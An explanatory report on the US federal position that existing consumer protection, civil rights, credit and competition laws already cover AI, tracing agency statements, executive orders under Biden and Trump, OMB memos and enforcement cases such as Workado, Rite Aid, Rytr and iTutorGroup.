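# US federal agencies' position that existing laws already cover AI

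## What four federal agencies said in April 2023

Since April 2023, US federal agencies have said that the consumer protection, civil rights, credit and competition laws they already enforce apply to artificial intelligence as they do to anything else. This position matters because Congress has not passed a law that specifically regulates AI across all fields. For most companies that build or use AI, these older statutes make up most of the federal law that covers it. The Biden administration used the position to widen enforcement, while the Trump administration has used it mainly to argue that new rules are unnecessary.

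*Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, a three-page text of 25 April 2023, is the usual reference point. In it, four officials pledged to protect people's rights whether a violation came about "through traditional means or advanced technologies": Rohit Chopra for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Kristen Clarke for the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, Charlotte Burrows for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and Lina Khan for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

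The four agencies enforce different laws against different groups. The FTC polices businesses in most sectors of the economy under the FTC Act, whose Section 5 bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The CFPB does similar work in consumer finance, where it supervises lenders and other financial firms and also acts against abusive practices and credit discrimination. The EEOC enforces the laws against job discrimination by employers, unions and employment agencies. The Civil Rights Division covers the widest range of subjects, from schools and housing to voting and criminal justice, so it deals with public bodies as well as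 private ones.

Three of the four agencies spend much of their time on discrimination, which a plaintiff can traditionally show in two ways. In a 2021 speech, *Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke Delivers Keynote on AI and Civil Rights*, Clarke distinguished disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms a protected group more. Disparate impact is important for AI because a scoring model has no intent that a plaintiff could prove. However, in June 2026 the Justice Department told the EEOC that the commission's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional, and the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind such guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Zheliabovskii (2026) pointed out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the department's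 opinion does not change the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act themselves, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

### The text of the joint statement

The officials defined their subject widely. By "automated systems" they meant "software and algorithmic processes, including AI" that automate workflows and help people complete tasks or make decisions. Taken literally, that includes a keyword filter for résumés, or a spreadsheet that adds up points on a loan application, which few people would call AI. The breadth costs the agencies nothing. If a statute forbids landlords to turn tenants away because of their race, nobody has to settle whether a landlord's software counts as AI before applying it. (Anyone drafting an AI statute does have to settle that.)

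In the statement's central sentence, the agencies wrote that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". Khan said in the FTC press release that day, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". In *Director Chopra's Prepared Remarks on the Interagency Enforcement Policy Statement*, Chopra made the same point about civil rights law and added that companies must take responsibility for the tools they use.

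At a Brookings Institution event that October, covered in MeriTalk's *EEOC Tackling AI Tech as Part of Core Mission*, Burrows explained why the four agencies felt the need to announce this. She said all the talk of new laws had encouraged the idea that "we're in a law-free zone here". The CFPB has also offered an economic reason for treating old and new technology alike. In a comment on AI in financial services, it said that firms have less to gain from investing in ways around the rules if regulators enforce them uniformly.

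Each agency gave examples. The CFPB had published a circular telling lenders that a complex or opaque model is no defense for breaking credit law. The Civil Rights Division had filed a statement of interest, a brief giving the government's view in a lawsuit between other parties, arguing that the Fair Housing Act applies to algorithms that screen tenants. The EEOC had explained how disability law applies to hiring software. The FTC cited a report on the inaccuracy and bias of AI tools. It also cited its warnings that a company may break the FTC Act by using tools with discriminatory effects, making unsupported claims about AI, or deploying AI without first assessing and reducing the risks. The FTC had also made firms destroy algorithms trained on data the firms should not have collected.

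Apart from the destroyed algorithms, every item on the list is an agency's own account of what a statute means or what worries it about the technology, and none is a court ruling. The agencies' reading may still be right, and much of it follows fairly directly from statutes that never mention technology. But a reader in April 2023 had to rely mostly on the agencies' own claims. The CFPB had stronger evidence outside the statement. Lewis (2023), in *Regulators take aim at rapidly developing AI technology*, reported a month later that the bureau had fined banks whose mismanaged automated systems led to wrongful foreclosures, car repossessions and lost benefit payments.

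In the rest of the statement, the officials named three sources of discrimination in automated systems: data, opacity, and design and use. Data can be unrepresentative or reflect past bias. Clarke had given the standard example in her 2021 speech. If a programmer trains a model only on the résumés of people a company has already hired, the model reproduces the preferences of whoever hired them. Data can also correlate with a protected trait, so that a system sorts people by race even though race is not an input.

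Opacity makes all of this hard to check, sometimes even for the developer. At the launch, Chopra cited an analysis of two million mortgage applications, in which algorithms were 80 percent more likely to deny Black families than white families with similar finances. Mortgage companies had replied that the researchers lacked some of the data that goes into the algorithms. That is a fair criticism of the statistic, since a missing variable could account for some of the gap. Chopra responded that if outsiders cannot see what goes into a decision, they cannot check the lender's innocent explanation either. In its release *Automated Systems and Advanced Technology Not an Excuse for Lawbreaking Behavior*, the CFPB also invited engineers and data scientists who knew of misconduct to report it.

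"Design and use" covers cases where developers do not understand the setting in which people will use their product. Clarke's speech also gives the example of video interview software that scores applicants on facial expression and tone of voice. It can mark down people who are deaf or have a speech disorder if its makers assumed that everyone's face and voice work the same way.

### Legal weight

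The joint statement has almost no legal effect. According to its closing note, it is informational, creates no rights or obligations, cannot be enforced, and is not "final agency action". That is an administrative law term for a decision that settles something and has legal consequences, which a party generally needs before it can challenge an agency in court. A company therefore could not violate the joint statement or sue over it, though it could violate the underlying statutes, which already applied before 25 April 2023.

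The law firm WilmerHale told clients that the statement contained nothing new, and took it as a tacit admission that comprehensive AI legislation was unlikely soon. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told Lewis it was a positive first step because it countered the claim that AI is entirely unregulated. He also wanted the agencies to study the AI market and publish their findings.

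On 12 May 2025, the CFPB announced in the Federal Register (2025) that it was withdrawing a long list of guidance documents, including the circular on complex credit models. The list also included two other documents that the bureau had promoted in 2023 as protection against misuse of AI, one on digital marketers and one on abusive practices. The bureau correctly noted in the same announcement that guidance is generally non-binding, so withdrawing the circular did not change the credit statute. But the bureau became less likely to act on that statute, because it also announced that it would cut its enforcement back to what statutes require.

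### What the April 2024 version added

In early April 2024, the agencies reissued the statement with new signatories. Bloomberg Law's *AI Discrimination Will Be Enforcement Target, Agencies Say* (2024) counted nine agencies, five of them new. The Justice Department also added its Consumer Protection Branch, which prosecutes fraud, so the text now mentioned criminal powers against AI-enabled scams. The new title replaced "discrimination and bias" with a list of bodies of law, as in the EEOC's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). The definition, the central sentence and the closing note stayed the same.

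| New department | What it pointed to |
|---|---|
| Education | Investigating complaints about discriminatory automated systems in educational technology, in programs with federal funding |
| Health and Human Services | A rule in progress on biased algorithms in health care, a finished rule on algorithmic transparency in electronic health records, and guidance that treats some AI tools for clinicians as medical devices |
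| Homeland Security | A policy for its own use of AI, which bars inappropriate reliance on race, religion and other traits |
| Housing and Urban Development | A warning to housing providers to avoid screening companies whose algorithms may contain bias or have not been shown to predict risk |
| Labor | Reviewing federal contractors' AI hiring tools like any other selection procedure, and asking contractors for documents about them |

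These entries differ in kind. Homeland Security described rules for itself, which have little to do with enforcing the law against companies. The older members had also updated their entries. The EEOC added a second document, on disparate impact, and the FTC replaced its list of warnings with an order banning one company from using facial recognition for surveillance.

Under existing statutes, Health and Human Services was writing regulations specifically about algorithms, and the CFPB had joined five other regulators in proposing a rule on the models that estimate home values. Officials who held that the law already applied to AI evidently saw no conflict in adding AI-specific rules under it.

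### Coverage, sufficiency and institutional choice

People who argue about whether "existing law covers AI" often mean different things. The coverage claim is that existing laws apply to conduct carried out with AI, with no exemption for the technology. The sufficiency claim is that existing laws deal with AI's harms well enough that new ones are not needed. A third issue, institutional choice, is whether sectoral enforcement, in which agencies each enforce their own statutes in their own field, works better than a single federal AI statute would.

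The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles someone who is refused a credit card to an adverse action notice stating the specific reasons. In its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB took the position that this duty applies even when a machine-learning model scored the applicant too low and nobody at the bank can say which inputs lowered the score. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the bank cannot just tell her that she did not reach the qualifying score or choose the closest reason on a sample form. It may use software that estimates afterward which inputs mattered, but it must be able to validate those estimates, which may be impossible with some models. A bank that cannot validate them has to stop using the model for credit decisions. The circular is no longer in effect, but Regulation B's wording does not depend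 on it.

Suppose the bank follows the law, and its notice tells the applicant that the reason was the age of her car, an example used in the official commentary on Regulation B. The bank must disclose that factor even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a debt, but it need not explain how or why it counted against her. She still cannot tell whether the model is any good, or whether the car's age is a proxy for something like race. The act also bans credit discrimination, but somebody would first have to discover it. The fact that the law applies does not settle whether it protects her well enough.

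A vendor might sell similar models to a landlord and an employer. Under sectoral enforcement, housing law governs the landlord, the EEOC deals with the employer, and the credit act's duty to give reasons applies only to creditors. Congress could instead impose one duty to explain on all of them, though a single rule might fit each field less well. Someone who finds today's laws inadequate could still prefer that Congress fix them one at a time. According to IAPP's *US House subcommittee hearing dives into privacy, AI legislative recommendations*, former FTC chair Jon Leibowitz told a House hearing that existing laws were "not an adequate match" for the misuse of AI and wanted a comprehensive AI law instead.

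### What the signatories said about new laws

In the joint statement, the four officials claimed only that existing laws cover AI. They came closest to saying those laws are sufficient when they remarked that established laws have "long served to protect individuals" as technology changed, but they did not argue against new legislation. Their remarks elsewhere suggest, if anything, that they wanted some.

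In 2021, Clarke said her division was studying whether "legislative solutions" might help with AI discrimination. She explained that a lawsuit can remedy the facts of only one case, and that protecting everyone requires stepping in while developers are still designing the system.

Khan's view on whether existing law is sufficient is the hardest to classify. Eight days after the joint statement, her New York Times essay *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How* (Khan, 2023) called the FTC "well equipped with legal jurisdiction" to handle the issues that AI raises. But her examples were matters of competition, such as collusion and mergers, and an agency can have jurisdiction over an issue without having adequate law to address it. By late September she was saying that it would be "really terrific for Congress to legislate", as quoted in The Hill's *FTC chair Khan says more clarity, firepower needed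 for AI fight ahead*. She asked for simple rules about which practices are allowed. She also complained about a shortage of staff, which is a separate problem from legal authority. The FTC had some 20 to 25 technologists in all.

Chopra was the most reserved. In a November 2023 interview, he neither asked for legislation nor objected to it. He said that "long-standing laws on the books" could deal with AI-driven fraud and abuse in finance, and that if Congress changed those laws, regulators should use the new versions too, according to Axios' *CFPB's Chopra* (2023).

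Burrows distinguished most clearly between whether existing law covers AI and whether it is sufficient. At the Brookings event where she rejected the idea of a "law-free zone", she also said that new authorities "might be needed and certainly welcome", and that the EEOC would meanwhile use the ones it had. Her position has not changed since she left office. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) defended disparate impact as one of the few legal reasons an employer has to check that a hiring model measures anything the job requires. She still called it "not a complete answer" to badly designed AI, and described older civil rights law as what workers have until Congress passes something better.

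## How two administrations divided AI work among the agencies

Six months after the joint statement, President Biden took the same approach across the executive branch through an executive order, a written instruction from the president to the agencies. A president can use one to tell agencies which of their powers to use, how soon and for what purpose, but not to give them powers that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

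### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. One of its principles restates the position that existing laws cover AI: using AI "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations". Biden promised new safeguards in the same passage, and did not claim that existing law was enough. He also invited the Attorney General to propose any legislation needed on AI in criminal justice, and asked the health department where it might need more statutory authority over AI in drug development.

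Most of the order assigns tasks with deadlines. The Secretary of Labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI. The Justice Department had 90 days to bring together the heads of the federal civil rights offices to discuss how they could use their powers against algorithmic discrimination. Neither task needed a new law, since these officials could already publish guidance and hold meetings.

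Biden was more careful with independent regulatory agencies such as the FTC and the CFPB, which Congress designed to work at some distance from the White House. He left them out of the order's definition of "agency" and "encouraged" them to act instead of directing them to. Under the order, for example, the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development "shall", and the director of the CFPB "is encouraged to", issue guidance on how screening tenants with criminal, eviction and credit records can break federal law. Biden made his weakest request to the FTC, which he encouraged to consider, "as it deems appropriate", whether to use its existing authorities to keep AI markets competitive and to protect consumers and workers. The FTC could have complied by considering this and taking no action.

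For the developers of the largest models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry in the interest of national defense. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The companies had to report:

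- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behavior

Until Commerce set its own threshold, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

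An executive order can put a new duty on private companies if a statute already lets the president impose it. The fit with the statute was looser here than in the other assignments. Biden justified the duty by saying the government had to verify that safe and reliable AI would be available, including for national defense, whereas the act is usually associated with factories and raw materials. The duty was limited to disclosure, and no company needed permission to train or release a model.

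### Rules for the government's own AI

Biden also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, to write rules for the government's use of AI. Its director, Shalanda Young, issued them on 28 March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

The memo does not regulate private companies. In a footnote, Young wrote that it "governs only agencies' own use of AI" and creates no rights or obligations for the public. In her example, the memo does not apply to an AI tool that an agency is examining to see whether it breaks the law, but does apply if the agency uses that tool to investigate somebody else. The memo affects companies only as suppliers, when an agency asks for test results or documents about a product it has bought.

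Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer. Most also had to publish a list of their AI uses every year. The strictest rules covered AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. By 1 December 2024, agencies had to apply minimum practices to such AI or stop using it, unless OMB granted an extension or the chief AI officer waived a practice in writing.

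Before using such a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, and have someone who had not helped develop it review the results. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. Once the system was in use, the agency had to monitor it and train its operators. If the system affected people's rights, those people also got protections, such as an appeal to a human.

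The government went beyond existing law in regulating its own AI. Young acknowledged that agencies already had risk management duties relevant to AI, and she added AI-specific ones that apply in every field. These duties bound even the FTC, which could ignore Biden's suggestions about other people's AI, because OMB's memo rests partly on two statutes about government AI, from 2020 and 2022, whose definition of "agency" includes independent regulators. This is only modest evidence for a general AI statute, since a government can put conditions on its own offices without working out what they would cost every business in the country.

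The Trump administration kept this arrangement. On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21, Russell Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Vought, the new director, wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and with less bureaucracy, but he still required chief AI officers, yearly inventories and minimum practices. Agencies must still stop using AI that does not comply. Like the earlier memo, M-25-21 covers only the government's own use of AI.

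| | Young's memo, M-24-10 | Vought's memo, M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| AI subject to minimum practices | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 365 days after the memo, so April 2026 |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between demographic groups, reduce harmful ones, and stop if the risk of unlawful discrimination remains | Assess possible effects on civil rights, describe planned remedies, and monitor for violations |
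| Decisions against a person | Tell the person, and offer human review | Offer human review and appeal, where appropriate |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Required where practicable | Not among the minimum practices |
| Public input | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate |

Of these changes, the loss of notice may matter most in practice, because someone who does not know that software helped deny her benefits has less reason to ask for a human to review the decision.

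### What Trump told agencies to do

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that he did so through Executive Order 14148. The better-known AI order, Executive Order 14179, came three days later and deals with what agencies had already done under Biden's order.

The order (Federal Register, 2025) required White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's Executive Order 14110 and identify anything that might stand in the way of "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions they identified, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. The advisers had 180 days to write an action plan, and OMB had 60 to revise M-24-10. The CFPB's 2022 circular on credit models and the 2023 joint statement both predated Biden's order,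 so the review did not require agencies to withdraw them.

The action plan followed on 23 July 2025. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), described the plan's goals as nonbinding, and the plan itself calls them recommendations. Several of these concern existing rules, as shown in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. OMB was to work with all agencies to find and repeal regulations, guidance and policy statements that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration were to allow sandboxes, where companies can test AI tools quickly in return for sharing their results.

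The administration's plan recommended a review of every FTC investigation begun under Biden, to make sure that none advanced "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also recommended reviewing the FTC's final orders and consent decrees, and changing or setting aside the burdensome ones. The FTC later set aside its order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. Under the plan, AI companies remain subject to Section 5, but the FTC is to give up some of its theories of liability, or arguments for why their conduct breaks the law. The administration also expected regulators to keep applying older laws, and it proposed guidelines to help agencies test AI systems "for compliance with existing law".

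Trump turned to the states on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register printed as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He objected to a "patchwork" of 50 regulatory regimes and singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to produce false results. He gave these instructions:

- The Attorney General must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
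- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and must deny some federal broadband money to states that have them, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
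- The chairman of the FTC must issue a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI models, explaining when it preempts, or displaces, state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

The last two assignments go to independent agencies and use the mandatory "shall". Biden had asked the FTC to consider using its powers. Trump gave its chairman 90 days to issue a statement and specified the subject and most of the conclusion. The FTC was still taking comments on a proposed statement in July 2026, well past the deadline.

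None of this overrides a state law by itself. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president's policy preferences do not. An FTC policy statement does not bind the courts, so a judge would still have to agree that the FTC Act of 1914 conflicts with a particular state's AI law.

Trump's order asked for a new federal law, though largely one that would keep states from passing their own. He wrote that he must work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would also protect children and respect copyrights, and he told two advisers to draft the legislation. In *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI*, the law firm Lathrop GPM takes the order's underlying message to be that existing federal laws are sufficient. That reading fits the administration's general attitude but not quite the order's text.

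The fourth text, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, mostly concerns cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The order's section on crime, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the plainest example of the position that existing laws already cover AI. It requires the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under existing laws on computer fraud, wire fraud and identity fraud. The order creates no new crimes, as Linklaters notes in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*.

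Trump's instruction extends to people who use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, to access data unlawfully. These statutes generally require that someone acted knowingly or with intent. They fit this case easily because a person meant to do it, but they would be much harder to apply to an agent that breaks into a system when nobody told it to.

The same order has a milder, voluntary counterpart to Biden's reporting duty, under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump added that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This clause only rules out reading such a power into the section, so Linklaters seems to overstate it by calling it a ban. The firm also warns clients, more convincingly, that a later president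 could easily revise or repeal the order.

### Disparate impact and the withdrawn guidance

Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, may be the order with the greatest consequences for the 2023 signatories, though it is not mainly about AI. In it, Trump told all agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing laws so far as they rest on disparate impact, and told the Justice Department, the EEOC, the CFPB, the FTC and others to reassess pending cases that relied on it.

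The effect of such an order depends on whether the legal rule comes from Congress or from an agency. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, so Trump could tell the EEOC to stop bringing such cases but could not repeal the provision. For programs that receive federal money, the rule against disparate impact came from agency regulations, so the Justice Department could repeal its version, which it did in December 2025.

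Guidance is even easier to remove. In January 2025, the EEOC took its AI documents off its website, including 2023 guidance that employers could often be liable for the effects of vendor-built hiring tools. The CFPB withdrew its circular on credit models that May. The underlying statutes still apply, but companies now have less official help understanding what those laws mean for their software.

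Each agency still applies its own statutes in its own field, and neither president used these orders to create a general AI regulator, but the priorities have changed. Federal prosecutors now have a stated priority of pursuing people who use AI agents to commit crimes such as breaking into a hospital's records. A company whose hiring model unintentionally rejects far more Black applicants than white ones faces much less risk of action by the EEOC than in 2023, though the applicants can still sue. The use of the FTC's Section 5 has changed most. In 2023 the commission was warning companies that using AI with discriminatory effects might violate it. Two years later, Trump ordered the FTC chairman to explain when the same section overrides state AI laws. Trump's leading example of a bad state law was a ban on algorithmic discrimination.

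## How existing statutes have been applied to AI products and decisions

An agency that brings a case over an AI product has to prove the same things it would have to prove in a case about a diet pill or a loan officer's decision. A violation is easiest to prove when a company has made a false claim in an advertisement, and harder when the complaint is about how a model behaves or what others might do with it.

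### Deceptive claims

Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect what people choose. The FTC does not have to prove that a claim fooled any particular customer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) also cites case law requiring companies to have a reasonable basis for their claims. The FTC can therefore act against an untested claim without proving it false.

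Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the National Law Review, the FTC cited independent tests in which the tool was 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. Workado had also told customers that it developed the tool with blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material. The FTC alleged, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, that the model was trained almost entirely on academic writing.

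The test applies directly to these facts. The 98 percent figure is a factual claim, a reasonable buyer would believe it, and it is material because people buy a detector for its accuracy. The commissioners voted 3-0 in April 2025 to accept a consent order, a settlement that binds the company without a court ruling on the law. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any accuracy claim, keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports for four years. The order does not set a minimum accuracy, so Workado could keep selling a detector that is right 53 percent of the time as long as it did not claim more.

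DoNotPay advertised an AI service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check its output. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The case was one of five in Operation AI Comply, the FTC's campaign against deceptive uses of AI. Three of the others were against sellers of online business schemes, who had promised buyers that AI would help them earn money.

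Applying Section 5 to false advertising about AI is among the least controversial kinds of AI enforcement. All five commissioners, Republicans and Democrats, supported the DoNotPay settlement. The FTC has kept bringing such cases under Trump, including one in August 2025 against Air AI over claims about what customers could earn with its tool.

### Unfair uses

A practice can be unfair without a false statement if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A small harm to many people can be substantial, as EPIC notes, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm.

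Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When the system reported a match, employees might follow the customer, search her, tell her to leave or call the police. The FTC alleged in a December 2023 complaint that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, a single stored photograph set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Employees also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

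The FTC treated false accusations and searches as substantial injury, which customers could not avoid because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system. Preventing theft is a benefit, but the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not taken basic precautions, such as testing the system's accuracy or keeping poor photographs out of it. It also alleged that the injury fell especially on Black, Asian, Latino and women customers. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. This is probably the best example of Section 5 being applied to a harmful AI decision, but the company settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's theory.

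Rytr, another target of Operation AI Comply, sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews from a few words of input. The FTC alleged that these reviews contained specific details the user had never supplied. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The commission argued that Rytr was giving people the means to deceive others, and that offering the review feature was unfair because it was likely to fill the market with fake reviews and had little or no legitimate benefit.

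The FTC's vote in the Rytr case was 3-2. Andrew Ferguson, then one of two Republican commissioners, wrote in dissent that a customer could use the same feature to draft an honest review, and that the FTC should not treat a tool as illegal because somebody might commit fraud with it. Rite Aid itself had used its system on people, and the injuries had already happened, whereas Rytr's feature could hurt consumers only if a subscriber posted a false draft and somebody relied on it. Ferguson had a point about that difference, but it's hard to think of an honest reason to generate tens of thousands of reviews.

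In December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order. By then Ferguson was chairman and the three Democrats who had outvoted him were gone. The commission said that the original complaint had not made out a violation of Section 5, and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The first reason is a legal judgment Ferguson had already reached in 2024. The second is a policy preference, and the administration had told the FTC in its AI action plan to look for such burdens. Congress had not amended Section 5 between the two decisions, so a company could not have predicted both from the statute alone.

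### Specific reasons for refusing credit

Credit law leaves the agencies less room for this kind of disagreement because it clearly requires a lender's notice to a refused applicant to state specific reasons. Under Regulation B, these must be the principal reasons and must relate to factors the lender actually considered.

The CFPB built its 2022 circular on that wording. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies whatever method a lender uses, even one the lender does not understand. The bureau also said the notice serves to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their chances next time. Both purposes matter more when the model is opaque. In a second circular in September 2023, the bureau applied the same reasoning to lenders that use unusual data. If a lender cuts somebody's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too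 vague a reason, and the lender may have to name the type of business or goods.

The principal reason for a denial is easy to find with a traditional scorecard, which gives each factor its own points. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender compare the applicant's points with the average among people who barely passed. Suppose those people averaged 45 points for payment history and 35 for income, and the applicant got 40 and 20. Her income is the principal reason, since it fell 15 points short while her payment history fell only 5 short.

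In many machine-learning models, no factor has a fixed number of points, because the effect of income may depend on debt, age of accounts and many other inputs. Software can estimate each input's contribution, but two reasonable methods may rank the inputs differently, which is why the CFPB wanted lenders to validate their estimates. Validation is also the weakest part of the duty in practice, because an applicant cannot tell a correct reason from one that is merely plausible.

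New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, after customers complained in 2019 that it gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. The regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The bank could identify the factors behind the disputed decisions, such as credit scores, debt and income. But the regulator criticized the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

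### Discrimination in hiring

The EEOC's best-known case about automated hiring was against iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, which excluded more than 200 qualified applicants. The case did not require anyone to interpret a model. One applicant found out by reapplying with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and getting an interview. In August 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle, while denying wrongdoing.

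This case, often called the EEOC's first AI discrimination case, is weak evidence of how existing law applies to AI. An age cutoff is ordinary intentional discrimination that a clerk could have carried out by hand. A model trained on past hiring decisions usually contains no such rule, so a plaintiff may have to rely on disparate impact, meaning the model's unequal effect on different groups.

The usual first check for adverse impact is the four-fifths rule, from 1978 federal guidelines. Suppose a screening tool passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. This is below four-fifths (0.8), so an agency would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would need to pass 48 women to reach 0.8.

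The rule is only a rough guide. If the tool had passed 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio would be the same, but that gap could easily arise by chance. With 100 of each, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. Even if the tool fails the test, the employer can defend it under the Civil Rights Act by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicants can still win if they identify a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

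Disparate impact liability remains in the Civil Rights Act after Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give such cases low priority. Private plaintiffs can still sue after filing a charge with the EEOC. They lose mainly the government's help, so they may have to find the evidence themselves, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how many other people a tool rejected. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software sued the vendor instead of the employers. A case against one vendor can cover far more applicants than a case against one employer. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 let it go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She has not found that the software discriminated.

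States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general used existing consumer protection and fair lending law to reach a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over allegations that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Colorado passed a new statute on AI decisions. Its legislature has since replaced that statute with one that measures AI systems against federal and state civil rights laws, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) explains.

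### The FTC's 2026 proposal on steering

In response to Trump's Executive Order 14365, the FTC voted 2-0 to propose its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which it released for comment on 1 July 2026. The commission argued that a company may be deceiving customers if it secretly steers an AI system toward objectives that they did not request and would not expect. This is a much broader use of Section 5 than in the Workado case. In *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the law firm Steptoe describes it as extending the concept of deception from claims about products to the design and optimization of models.

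The FTC maintains that AI companies have represented to the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to achieve what users ask for and expect, within technical limits, so users reasonably expect a system to aim for accuracy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC gives the example of a developer that violates this expectation by secretly training a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". Ordinary hallucinations, or false outputs that come from the technology's limits, are not violations in themselves, though a company may still break the law by understating how often they happen. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks are also allowed.

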